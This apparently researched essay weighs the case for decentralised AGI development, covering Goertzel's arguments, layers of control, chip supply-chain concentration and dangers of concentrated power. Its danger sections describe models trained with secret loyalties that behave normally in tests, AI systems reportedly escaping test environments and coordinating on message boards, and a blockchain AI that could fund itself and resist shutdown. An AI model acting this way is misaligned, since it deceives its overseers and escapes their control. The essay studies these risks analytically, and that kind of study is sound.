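# The case for decentralised development of artificial general intelligence

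## The argument and the people who make it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. A handful of large companies, most of them American or Chinese, lead the effort to build it. Advocates of decentralised development argue that many independent parties should build and run AGI, so that no single company or government can decide what it learns, who may use it or when to switch it off. Some of them also believe that a decentralised project could reach AGI before the companies do.

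The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has made some version of this argument since the 1990s. He leads SingularityNET, a project that has worked since 2017 to connect AI programs across many computers without a central owner. Other advocates share parts of his case and reject or ignore the rest.

### Basic terms

Researchers contrast AGI with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as recognising faces or ranking search results. Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) defines it as a system at least as smart as humans that can also invent original solutions to the world's most pressing problems. Someone who doesn't require originality could announce that AGI has arrived before any system meets this definition. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which an AI system is far more capable than any human in nearly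 every field.

Most current AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by passing huge quantities of data through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. They usually then freeze the weights, and people run the finished model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. Training and running a model both require processing power, known as compute. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, uses a great many specialised chips for weeks or months, while answering one question takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

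When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Open source in the strict sense also includes the code, the training data and the methods, under a licence that lets others reuse and change them. Neither kind of release is the same as decentralised development, because if one company trained the model, that company chose what it learned, even though thousands of people may run it.

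### From open source to decentralisation

Goertzel traces his interest to the early web. In a 2026 debate that the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel recalled being convinced that AI should grow the way the internet had, with nodes on machines all over the world co-ordinating without a central owner.

Goertzel's fullest early defence of openness is *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), written with Joel Pitt. They believe nobody can guarantee the good behaviour of a mind much more capable than our own, so they look for ways to improve the odds. They prefer an open project partly because outsiders find bugs in public code, and theorists can point out flaws in a design that a closed team would never have shown them. They also think secrecy protects less than it seems to, because someone may subvert a closed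 group's leaders, take its work by force or tempt a member to defect. And they distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints".

Goertzel and Pitt also consider the danger that terrorists could copy the public code and build something destructive with it. They reply that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public in 2012 and terrorist groups made little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups seldom have the skill to turn published research into working systems. They admit that they cannot say how far this holds, and they present their preference for openness as an intuition rather than a proof. Their reply also depends on engineering skill being scarce, which it would no longer be if an AGI supplied it on request.

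They also do not expect governments to stop the work. After an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is near, some countries might ban AGI research. Others would carry on for the economic advantage, and a hidden AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear test. A ban before that moment would depend on a clear line between narrow AI and early AGI. A workshop of a dozen AGI researchers had recently tried to devise tests for that line but reached no definitive result.

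Parts of the 2012 paper point towards decentralisation, but it does not yet argue for it. One proposal, which draws on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, is a community of AGIs with similar power and ethics that correct any member that goes wrong. Goertzel and Pitt recognise that this could fail if one member improved itself too fast for the others to restrain it. They also consider an extremely centralised plan, an "AGI Nanny", and find no reason in principle why it couldn't succeed. This single system would have the power to watch and police the whole world and to block premature work on superintelligence.

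The last of the nine proposals is to develop AGI sooner. The same ideas produce slower progress on slower computers, so starting early gives ethical theory time to keep up. It also gets ahead of people who care less about ethics and could later rely on brute computing power. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt wrote that practical work was in no danger of getting ahead of ethical theory. Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that trillion-dollar companies were now seriously pursuing AGI, so that reason for haste largely no longer applies.

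The argument changed between those dates. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) still thinks the benefits of open code outweigh its risks, but says open code has not proved enough. Modern AI gets its abilities from combining code with large amounts of data, and he expects AGI to learn from its own continuing experience. An owner could therefore publish all the code and still keep control through private data and an opaque live system, and Goertzel's response to this problem was SingularityNET.

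In the 2021 paper, Goertzel also doubts that mature ethics can grow in the systems built by the best-funded AI projects, which he sums up as "selling, killing, spying and gambling". These projects train systems to pursue the goals of a company or an army without question, which leaves no room for experiment and self-reflection. He suggests that a democratic, decentralised network would be more likely to leave that room, but he calls this a hypothesis and leaves its defence to other work. This hypothesis is separate from the worry about power, because a network could keep AGI out of any tyrant's hands and still give it poor values. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, a newspaper column from about the same period, Goertzel wants thinking machines under the control of "a vast network of people", but he concedes that decentralisation is not good in itself and can work better or worse than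 centralisation.

By 2026 he had added a timetable, telling Shapira that he expects human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and a significantly superhuman system within six to twelve months after that. He fears that short interval most, because people will then hold systems of about human ability and try to use them for their own ends. He thinks the realistic choice for those months is between many groups in every country, each with its own AGI, and a few heads of state who each control a big one. He regards a benevolent world government that sets the pace for everyone as science fiction. He is less worried about the period after superintelligence arrives. He thinks a network of superintelligences would co-operate closely, because agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that hide them.

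Shapira asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that halved the time to everyone's next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it, because he expects to reach AGI before the large companies and would still arrive first. His reasoning depends on that expectation being right. Halving everyone's remaining time preserves the order of arrival but also halves the leader's margin, and if a large company is ahead, turning the dial only makes that company's AGI arrive sooner.

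### The four contenders

In a conversation that the journalist John Koetsier, in *Global Superintelligence Arms Race*, summarises, Goertzel named four main competitors:

- US government interests
- the large US technology companies
- China and its technology firms
- open-source AI communities

He thinks AGI is more or less inevitable because of the value it creates, so what matters to him is who wins. He supports the open-source communities, though he grants that openness makes misuse easier.

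The list is rough. It includes only two governments, and its entries overlap because American and Chinese firms publish some of the models that open-source developers build on. Open-source communities also have no common budget or leadership, so it is hard to say what winning would mean for them.

In his newspaper column, Goertzel gave a good explanation of why decentralised projects might lose, using a model from Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality*. Players bet against one another repeatedly on random events. In many such games, a player who can afford larger losses wins more on average, because they can take risky but favourable bets. A small early advantage then compounds until one player owns nearly everything. If AI development works like that, a poorer project that plays by the same rules falls further behind with each round. Goertzel concluded that the rules must change,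 and in the column he hoped that new kinds of money would change them. In 2026 he told Shapira that he did not aim to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. He hoped instead to rely on a community of volunteer developers, like the one behind the Linux operating system, and the spare capacity of everyone's phones and laptops.

### Five premises

Put together, the case for decentralised AGI has five premises:

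1. AGI under the control of a few companies or states is gravely dangerous.
2. The race to build AGI is not settled in their favour.
3. Many independent parties can build AGI together.
4. Spreading the capability does not create a worse danger.
5. Under stated conditions, the result would benefit humans and other sentient beings, meaning all beings that can have good or bad experiences.

According to premises 1 and 4, decentralised AGI would be less dangerous than the alternative, and according to premises 2 and 3, someone could build it in time. Only premise 5 gives a reason to expect something good from it, rather than something less bad.

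Without premise 1, there is no motive to decentralise development. A few well-run companies under ordinary regulation would be enough, and co-ordinating thousands of strangers would take work but add little safety.

Premise 2 could be false even if premise 1 is true. The danger would then be real, but a rival project would come too late to avert it. Opponents of concentrated control would do better to work on laws and audits, or on persuading the winners to share. How much they would have lost depends on how long the first project to succeed keeps its lead. On Goertzel's timetable, the outcome may already be decided by the time a project one year behind finishes. Someone who expects slower progress, with several developers close together, can give up premise 2 and keep most of the rest of the argument.

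If premise 3 fails, independent parties can still run models that others have trained and published, as long as the publishers are willing. Publishers can change their minds. Meta had championed open models for years, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution about releases (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

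If premise 4 is false and wide access is deadlier than concentrated control, the conclusion reverses, because every success in building AGI jointly makes matters worse. Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension, because whatever lets strangers build AGI without anyone's permission makes it hard for anyone to stop them. Clifton and colleagues, who favour decentralisation, concede that an AI operating through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, could earn its own money, buy more data and computing power, and prove difficult to shut down. They add that people might also be unable to shut down an AGI on a company's servers.

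If premise 5 fails, decentralised AGI would be at most the lesser evil. That might still be a reason to spread control over systems that others will build anyway, but not a reason to hurry. Goertzel wants to move fast because he expects benefits such as cures for ageing and an end to scarcity, and because he believes people can design and raise a compassionate AGI. He told Shapira that he has a mathematical argument that a suitably built system which starts out compassionate will probably stay so as it rewrites itself, provided it is already well above human level. He has no such argument for a system that starts out nasty, and he could not extend the proof to a system that has only just reached human level, which is the stage that worries him most.

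### Other advocates

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic and "acc" for acceleration. It would speed up technologies selectively, favouring those that protect people or spread power. Goertzel told Shapira that he is closer to d/acc than to e/acc, a movement for faster technology with fewer reservations, but he also wants to reach AGI first, which d/acc does not call for.

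The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, wants broad access to "a multitude of AI models", so that widely spread capabilities check one another. He does not require open weights or shared ownership, and several rival companies with closed models could provide much of what he describes. His case rests on premises 1 and 4. He puts the burden of proof on those who reject premise 4, arguing that fear of concentrated power has more than a century of history behind it, whereas fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. That contrast was already weakening, and less than three weeks later Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) mentioned AI systems that were breaking out of their test environments and comparing notes on message boards.

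Zuckerberg's manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*, prompted the Axios report. It defends open models, although he heads one of the companies whose power the other advocates fear. In passages quoted in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he rejects the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power, and he opposes restrictions on foreign open models even though he wants American ones to lead. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, agrees about openness but distrusts Zuckerberg, who in his view began to see the dangers of concentrated power at about the time Meta fell behind in AI. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) goes further, arguing that if everyone used Meta's models, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open.

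Another argument concerns ownership. Clifton and colleagues, writing for Algovera, a group that uses a blockchain to fund AI projects, want the people who use and supply AI systems to hold stakes and votes in them. They cite a 2018 petition by 4,000 Google employees that persuaded the company to give up a military contract. The employees had no vote, so management could still reverse the decision at any time. Clifton and colleagues also point to the people who label training data, who usually receive a single payment for helping to automate their own jobs and could instead own part of the data they create. The same reasoning would give people who lend computers for training a share in the finished model. These claims would still have some force if premise 1 were false, because people whose data and labour go into a model could ask for part of its earnings however safely a company ran it.

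## What "decentralised" means

An AI project can be decentralised in one respect and centralised in another. For example, a person who owns a stake in a model may have no say in what it learns and no access to the machines that run it. It therefore helps to consider five layers separately: the chips and data centres, the training process, the code and weights, the decisions about goals and rules, and the running system.

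### Five layers and their tests

The test for each layer is who could stop it, change it or shut others out. A company's power to do these things matters even if it has no intention of using it, because its owners or plans may change.

At the level of chips and data centres, a government can stop a project by banning exports of the processors it needs, and a cloud company can stop it by closing the project's account. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists less drastic powers that suppliers have, such as rationing scarce capacity, setting licence terms and changing the interfaces that other people's software relies on. A project that buys chips is better protected than one that rents them, because its chips keep working if the supplier refuses to sell more. But most projects have to rent, and only a few companies own most of the supply. Epoch AI's *hyperscalers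 control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Whether a training process is decentralised depends on who can halt a run, choose the data and decide which contributors may join. Many people may supply machines or data without having any of these powers.

The code and weights are the easiest layer to disperse. A developer who keeps them private can alter them or refuse access at any time, but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded after publication. The developer can still attach conditions to the licence, keep the training data private and withhold the next version. Openness therefore gives outsiders power over copies of a finished model but not over how the developer makes the next one. Development can also be decentralised without being open, as it would be if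 ten hospitals trained a medical model under joint control and kept its weights to themselves.

Decisions about goals and rules cover what a model should do, what it should refuse and when to release it. The power to make these decisions differs from the power to block them. Suppose ten governments run a laboratory and every decision needs all ten votes. No government can impose a goal on the others, but any one of them can stop a release. If six votes are enough, no single government can do either, and four governments can be outvoted every time.

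The last layer is the running system, meaning the live copies of a model and the memories, user accounts and data they accumulate. Whoever operates the servers can switch the system off, rewrite its instructions or lock people out. The operator can be a different party from the developer that trained the model.

### Distributed and decentralised training

People often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose separate meanings in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one central organisation co-ordinates machines at distant sites. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central organisation co-ordinates them.

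They sort training runs by the number of sites and the number of parties in charge. xAI trained its Grok 3 model at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites but was the only party in charge. INTELLECT-1, which contributors trained over the internet, had many sites and many parties. The authors give no example of the fourth combination, many parties at one site, but a laboratory that several governments built together would fit.

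A single location may not be able to supply enough electricity to train the largest models. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. A company can instead place a copy of the model in each of several data centres, train each copy on part of the data and regularly combine the changes. It keeps all the control it would have had with one large data centre.

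Some of the confusion arises because the meaning of "decentralised" has changed. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (Kersic and Turkanovic, 2024) notes that earlier researchers also used the word for distributed systems. Blockchain developers later gave it its current sense, in which a network has no central governance and no single point of failure.

Kersic and Turkanovic illustrate the difference with federated learning, in which many devices train local copies of a model on their own data. The devices send a server only their changes to the model, and the server merges them. The data stay on the devices, but the server's owner still controls the process. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can replace the server. Control then depends partly on who can amend the contract.

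Kryś and colleagues write that training can be centralised through a single server that merges copies of the model, or through an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. Removing the server may therefore not be enough to decentralise a project, since the organisation can remain. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues wrote that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for it.

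### Six hard cases

Few projects get the same answer at every layer. The table gives typical answers for six cases, though a particular project's licence, contracts or voting rules could change them.

| Case | Chips and data centres | Training process | Code and weights | Goals and rules | Running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from Meta or DeepSeek | Few: the developer's data centres and its chip suppliers | One: the developer | Many: anyone can copy and alter the weights | One for the original; many for altered copies | Many: anyone with enough hardware |
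| One company training across several sites | Few: the company and its chip suppliers | One: the company | One, unless it publishes them | One: the company | One: the company |
| Volunteers training on rented Nvidia chips | Few: cloud companies and Nvidia | Many contributors, often with one organiser | Many, if the project publishes them | Often one: the organiser | Many, if the project publishes the weights |
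| Blockchain marketplace for AI services | Few or many: each seller owns or rents machines | Many: each seller trains or buys its own model | Each seller controls its own | Sellers set their own goals; whoever can amend the contracts sets the market's rules | Many: each seller can switch off only its own service |
| Linux | Many: it runs on ordinary computers from many makers | No training; many programmers write the code | Many: anyone can copy and alter the code | A few maintainers for the main version; anyone for a rival version | Many: every owner runs a separate copy |
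| Multinational public laboratory | Few: the laboratory and its chip suppliers | One: the laboratory | Depends on what its members agree | Several governments | One: the laboratory |

The company that trains across several sites is the most centralised of the six, although its machines may be hundreds of kilometres apart. Meta and DeepSeek are harder to classify because each makes every choice about its model until release, after which thousands of people can run their own versions.

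A marketplace that runs on a blockchain is not necessarily decentralised. In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) see blockchains as a counterweight to the concentration of AI, but concede that using one does not guarantee decentralisation, which depends on design, governance and implementation. A marketplace could have a thousand sellers who all rent from the same cloud company or resell the same company's model. If that company withdrew, the services would stop working, although the blockchain would continue to record payments for them.

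Linux comes closest to being decentralised at every layer, which may be why Goertzel cites it as a model for volunteer AI development. A small group decides what enters the main version, but because the code is the whole product, a dissatisfied programmer can copy it and start a rival version on an ordinary computer. Someone who copies a model's weights gets a working model, but to train a better one they also need data and a large amount of compute. So the comparison with Linux holds well for running and adapting AI models, but much less well for making them.

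The public laboratory reverses the pattern of an open-weight release. Several governments share the decisions, which most AI companies keep to themselves, while one institution trains and runs the system. It would also have to buy chips. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's latest semiconductor plan, said Europe has no alternative to American chip designs, according to a report relayed by Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia*. A European laboratory could therefore have a democratic council and still depend on a supplier that the council doesn't control.

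### The weakest layer

The public laboratory's difficulty is a general one. Control of one indispensable layer can undo dispersal at all the others.

A little arithmetic makes this precise. Suppose a system needs all five layers to keep working. For each layer, count the smallest number of parties that could halt it by acting together, and call these numbers k₁ to k₅. The smallest number that could halt the whole system is then

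k = min(k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄, k₅).

A training run with 10,000 volunteers might survive until half of them left. But if they all rent machines from the same two cloud companies, k is at most 2, and if one government can order both companies to stop, k is 1. Recruiting more volunteers who rent from the same companies would not raise k in either case.

The formula covers only the power to stop. A chip supplier can prevent a training run, but it can't choose what the model learns or read its users' conversations. It can, however, use its veto to bargain, supplying chips only on conditions that may affect layers it doesn't control directly.

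The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures where such vetoes are likely to be using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, shown in the last column below.

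| Market | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | about 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | about 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

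On these figures, public argument about AI monopolies focuses on the most competitive part of the supply chain, though the real difference between that part and the others is probably smaller. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and it leaves out everyone who uses a company's chatbot directly. Several of the chip figures are market analysts' estimates. Still, the chip-printing machines would have only one supplier under any reasonable correction.

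Akimitsu also explains why price is a poor guide to this kind of power. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so an input that accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost could double in price and add only about 0.1%. But if nobody will sell the input, the manufacturer cannot make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

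Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, both holds this power and is subject to it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models. Yet *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that Nvidia relies on TSMC and Samsung to make its chips, on three companies for memory and on contractors to assemble the finished systems.

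Developers also differ in how much they depend on Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips that Google designed itself, so it could survive a dispute with Nvidia better than a volunteer project could. Advanced packaging, which nearly all current AI accelerators need and TSMC dominates, would be harder for Google to do without than Nvidia's chips.

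A supply chain also gives an incomplete picture of what governments can do. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which ranks organisations by who supplies whom, places chip and infrastructure suppliers near the top and the US government among the buyers near the bottom. The paper warns that its data are incomplete, but even with perfect data the ranking would be misleading about government power, because a government can forbid a sale without being a supplier.

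Recent events at Nvidia show how direct this influence can be. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the board acted after hearing from senior levels of the US government, and that President Trump claimed to have persuaded it. A project that depends on Nvidia may therefore also depend on the US government.

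### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, an important site for distributing open models, for $12.93 billion. Developers use the site to publish and download models, data and software. By Nvidia's count, more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models.

Nvidia promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require anyone to use Nvidia chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that some commentators doubted this settled the matter, because Nvidia could keep its promise and still arrange for models on the site to run fastest on its own hardware. Developers would then have a reason to choose Nvidia even though they weren't required to.

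The purchase was still incomplete in November. It needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to close it in the first half of 2027. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which relies on two unnamed people, US Justice Department officials asked in October whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

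Huang's brief departure also showed how much the promise depended on him. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* describes developers' concern that a new chief executive might not share his enthusiasm for open models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, pledged to keep supporting such models whatever happened at Nvidia, but Nvidia could overrule him after the purchase.

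Even so, Hugging Face is a weaker example of the problem than chips are. If the site removed a model, anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere, and the main losses would be convenience and an audience. Nobody can replace an advanced chip factory that easily. Advocates of decentralisation should worry about the combination, because the company that sells most of the chips would also own the site where most developers look for models to run on them.

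### Leaving and copying

Advocates can reply that decentralisation is worth having even when one layer remains concentrated. If a company raises its prices, censors its chatbot or starts to exploit its users' data, people who have the weights of an open model can run it themselves or pay a different company to run it. Meta could stop publishing models, as Zuckerberg has hinted it might, but it could not take back those that people already have. Knowing that users can leave may also discourage a company from treating them badly.

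Chokepoints are also imperfect. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman complaining, at a hearing in December 2026, about chip smuggling and about Chinese developers who reportedly used advanced American chips remotely from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If these reports are right, even a determined government has trouble closing the chip layer completely. However, the chairman wanted to close the gaps, and stricter rules on remote access could also restrict a volunteer project that rents machines abroad.

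The right to leave is useful only to someone who has an alternative. Kryś and colleagues observe that running an open model at scale requires specialised compute, which is usually in central clusters and costs more than most people or organisations can afford. A programmer can run a small model on a laptop, but a country that wanted to replace a foreign company's AI service for all its citizens would need data centres.

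Copies are good protection against a company that mistreats its customers, but they offer much less against one that builds a superintelligence in private, because the public would have copies only of older and weaker systems.

Goertzel's doubts about open source start from a similar gap between the copy and the original. An AGI that kept learning would owe much of its ability to experience that the published code doesn't contain. If it had spent five years talking to 100 million people, anyone who downloaded its code would get a system with none of that experience. The owner would still have the experienced system and could decide how to use it.

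Publishing the weights as well would narrow this gap, at least for current models, whose weights stay fixed after training. If a system learned every day, its published copies would become increasingly outdated. Goertzel therefore concluded that the live system had to be decentralised. His designs include a shared store of knowledge whose parts belong to different owners, and a common language in which AI programs can describe their abilities and arrange to work together. He acknowledges that decentralising a live system is much harder than publishing code. It would deal with the problems of private data and opaque operation, but the system would still need chips from the same few manufacturers.

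## The danger of control by a few companies or states

Four arguments support premise 1, that AGI under the control of a few companies or states is gravely dangerous. A small group could use AGI to seize power. AGI's owners could train it to pursue only profit or military advantage. One group could lock in its own values for everyone. Or people could gradually lose influence over companies and governments that no longer need their work. Having more independent developers would greatly reduce some of these dangers but do little about others.

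### Seizing power

A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a president who refuses to leave office needs officials who will cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse particular orders, or stand aside while somebody else overthrows the government.

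In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Seizing power has required the co-operation of many people, and the risk that some would refuse has held would-be dictators back.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of many of these people, including soldiers, officials and intelligence analysts.
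3. A few people at the head of a company or government could decide whom the AI systems obey.
4. Those few could then seize power with hardly any willing helpers.

A simple model shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot needs n people, and each independently has a probability p of refusing or raising the alarm. The probability that everyone goes along with it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each person needed for a plot has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people then has about a 13% chance of getting everyone's co-operation, and a plot that needs 10 has about an 82% chance. This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because people don't decide independently, and a soldier who sees everyone else obey is more likely to obey too. Still, replacing most of the participants with obedient AI would make a plot easier even if the remaining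 people were as honest as before.

In the simplest route that Davidson and colleagues describe, an AI workforce openly obeys one leader instead of the law. A developer could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests but covertly serve a particular person or group later. Or the leaders of one project could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it for planning, hacking or weapons design while everyone else relied on weaker ones.

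A head of state would gain most from an openly loyal AI workforce, because the government already commands the army and the main obstacle is that soldiers may refuse orders. A company has no army, but it decides what goes into its models, so it could gain control of the armed forces by selling them systems that are secretly loyal to the company.

Step 2 is the least certain. Controlling a country takes a physical presence as well as good plans, so the plotters would need large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons. Step 3 depends on developers being able to make AI systems reliably obedient. If they can't, the plotters might lose control of the coup. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. If that worked, an automated army could be harder to misuse than a human one.

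With many independent developers, one group would find it harder to keep a decisive lead, and more outside experts could check AI models for secret loyalties. But decentralisation would not stop a dictator from automating an army. Open weights might even help a dictator whose country could not train a capable model of its own.

### Profit and military advantage

Goertzel complained that the best-funded AI projects train systems to serve a company or an army without question. The reasoning is that whoever pays for a system chooses its goal, usually one that is easy to measure, such as revenue, and training rewards the system for reaching it. A more capable system will reach that goal more often, and may do more damage to things nobody thought to measure.

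Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments already reward some behaviour that harms people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. A tobacco company with an AGI could use it to write a different message for every voter.

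They also cite an argument by D. Leggett that, where regulation is weak, the law can oblige a corporation to harm human welfare if its shareholders would benefit. That is a strict reading of company law, since directors usually have considerable discretion. Even so, directors who repeatedly give up profits may lose their jobs to people who won't.

A state that fears its rivals has reason to favour whatever AI is best at winning wars, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on humans for defence to fall behind states that hand more power to machines. A government may therefore train its AGI mainly for military advantage even if its leaders would prefer not to.

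This argument is about owners' motives, though, and has little to do with their number. A monopoly with secure profits can afford to give up some revenue for safety, while a thousand small developers close to bankruptcy may be less willing to do so. Decentralisation would help only if the new owners had different motives, and people who rent their computers to a network also want to profit.

### One group's values

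A developer has to decide what a model will refuse to do and how it will answer questions people disagree about. When people use many different models, a bad decision by one developer does limited harm. If most people relied on the same AGI for news, education and advice, its developer's choices would influence what a whole society believed. If the AGI were also powerful enough to stop anyone from replacing it, later generations could not correct those choices.

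Control by a few could be dangerous even if the people in charge had good intentions. If a group of thoughtful Europeans in 1750 had been able to impose their moral views on everyone permanently, they would probably have denied women the vote, and many would have accepted slavery. People today have no good reason to think they are the first generation without serious moral mistakes.

Companies and states both pose this danger, but a state can also ban the alternatives. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that protected its citizens from harmful AI-generated culture would gain great power over how they understand the world.

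Decentralisation addresses this danger more directly than any of the others, because people who dislike a model's values can alter it or use another. The protection is incomplete, since models with different owners may have been trained on much the same text. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat produced a volatile and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, which became part of the training data for later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney. Having many developers therefore doesn't guarantee that their models will have independent outlooks, nor does it settle whose values a jointly run network would follow.

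### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a process they call gradual disempowerment, which requires no coup or malicious actor. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

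In the United States, workers' pay has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so businesses make those things. If AI does most of the work, most of the money will stop going to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want.

States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies could also become less responsive. It would lose little tax revenue by neglecting schools, and if AI also ran its police and army, it would have less to fear from protests.

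Competition drives this process. A company that insists on careful human oversight will be slower than a rival that lets AI make the decisions, and may eventually go out of business. Even if every AI system did what its owner asked, people would still lose influence overall. In a milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In a worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

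Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them, and that the feedback in it always makes matters worse. People who see their jobs disappearing may organise, and politicians may respond to them. The expectation of powerful AI could set off a major social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a new military technology creates possibilities, but people decide whether to pursue them.

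Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, which is a good objection to the idea of a smooth and unopposed slide. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check, but reply that the connections between them can also carry harm, as when rich companies influence the laws meant to restrain them. Jedlička does not show that resistance will succeed. Its chances are probably best while employers and governments still need people, because a strike has little force when nobody needs the workers.

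Decentralisation doesn't remove the danger of gradual disempowerment. Ten thousand independent AI owners would face the same pressure to replace people that ten companies would, and might find it harder to agree on limits. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a weak argument for premise 1, although it may well be the most important of the four dangers.

| Danger | From companies | From states | With many independent developers |
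|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Mainly through secret loyalties and exclusive access | Mainly through loyal AI in the army and civil service | Smaller, but a government could still automate its army |
| Narrow goals | Profit | Military advantage | About the same, unless the new owners have different motives |
| One group's values | Yes | Yes, and a state can ban alternatives | Much smaller, though models may learn from the same text |
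| Gradual loss of influence | Companies need fewer workers | States need fewer taxpayers and soldiers | About the same or worse |

### The case for a few accountable developers

The first argument against decentralisation is that a few companies are easier to regulate. An inspector can visit five companies, read their records and interview their staff, and a court can fine any that break the rules or order them to stop. Nobody can inspect 10,000 volunteers in 60 countries in the same way, and it may not be clear which of them is responsible for what their model does.

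When a few companies control a dangerous model, they can keep it secure by guarding the weights, monitoring how customers use it and switching it off if something goes wrong. An open project gives up these safeguards when it publishes its weights.

Co-ordination is also easier with only a few developers. If AI systems began to behave in alarming ways, the heads of five companies could meet and agree to pause. They would have to trust or verify one another, which is difficult, but they would know who had to agree. In an open network, a pause would fail if a small minority with enough computers carried on. To counter gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on how much AI systems may own or decide without human approval, but they warn that such limits work much less well unless nearly everyone adopts them.

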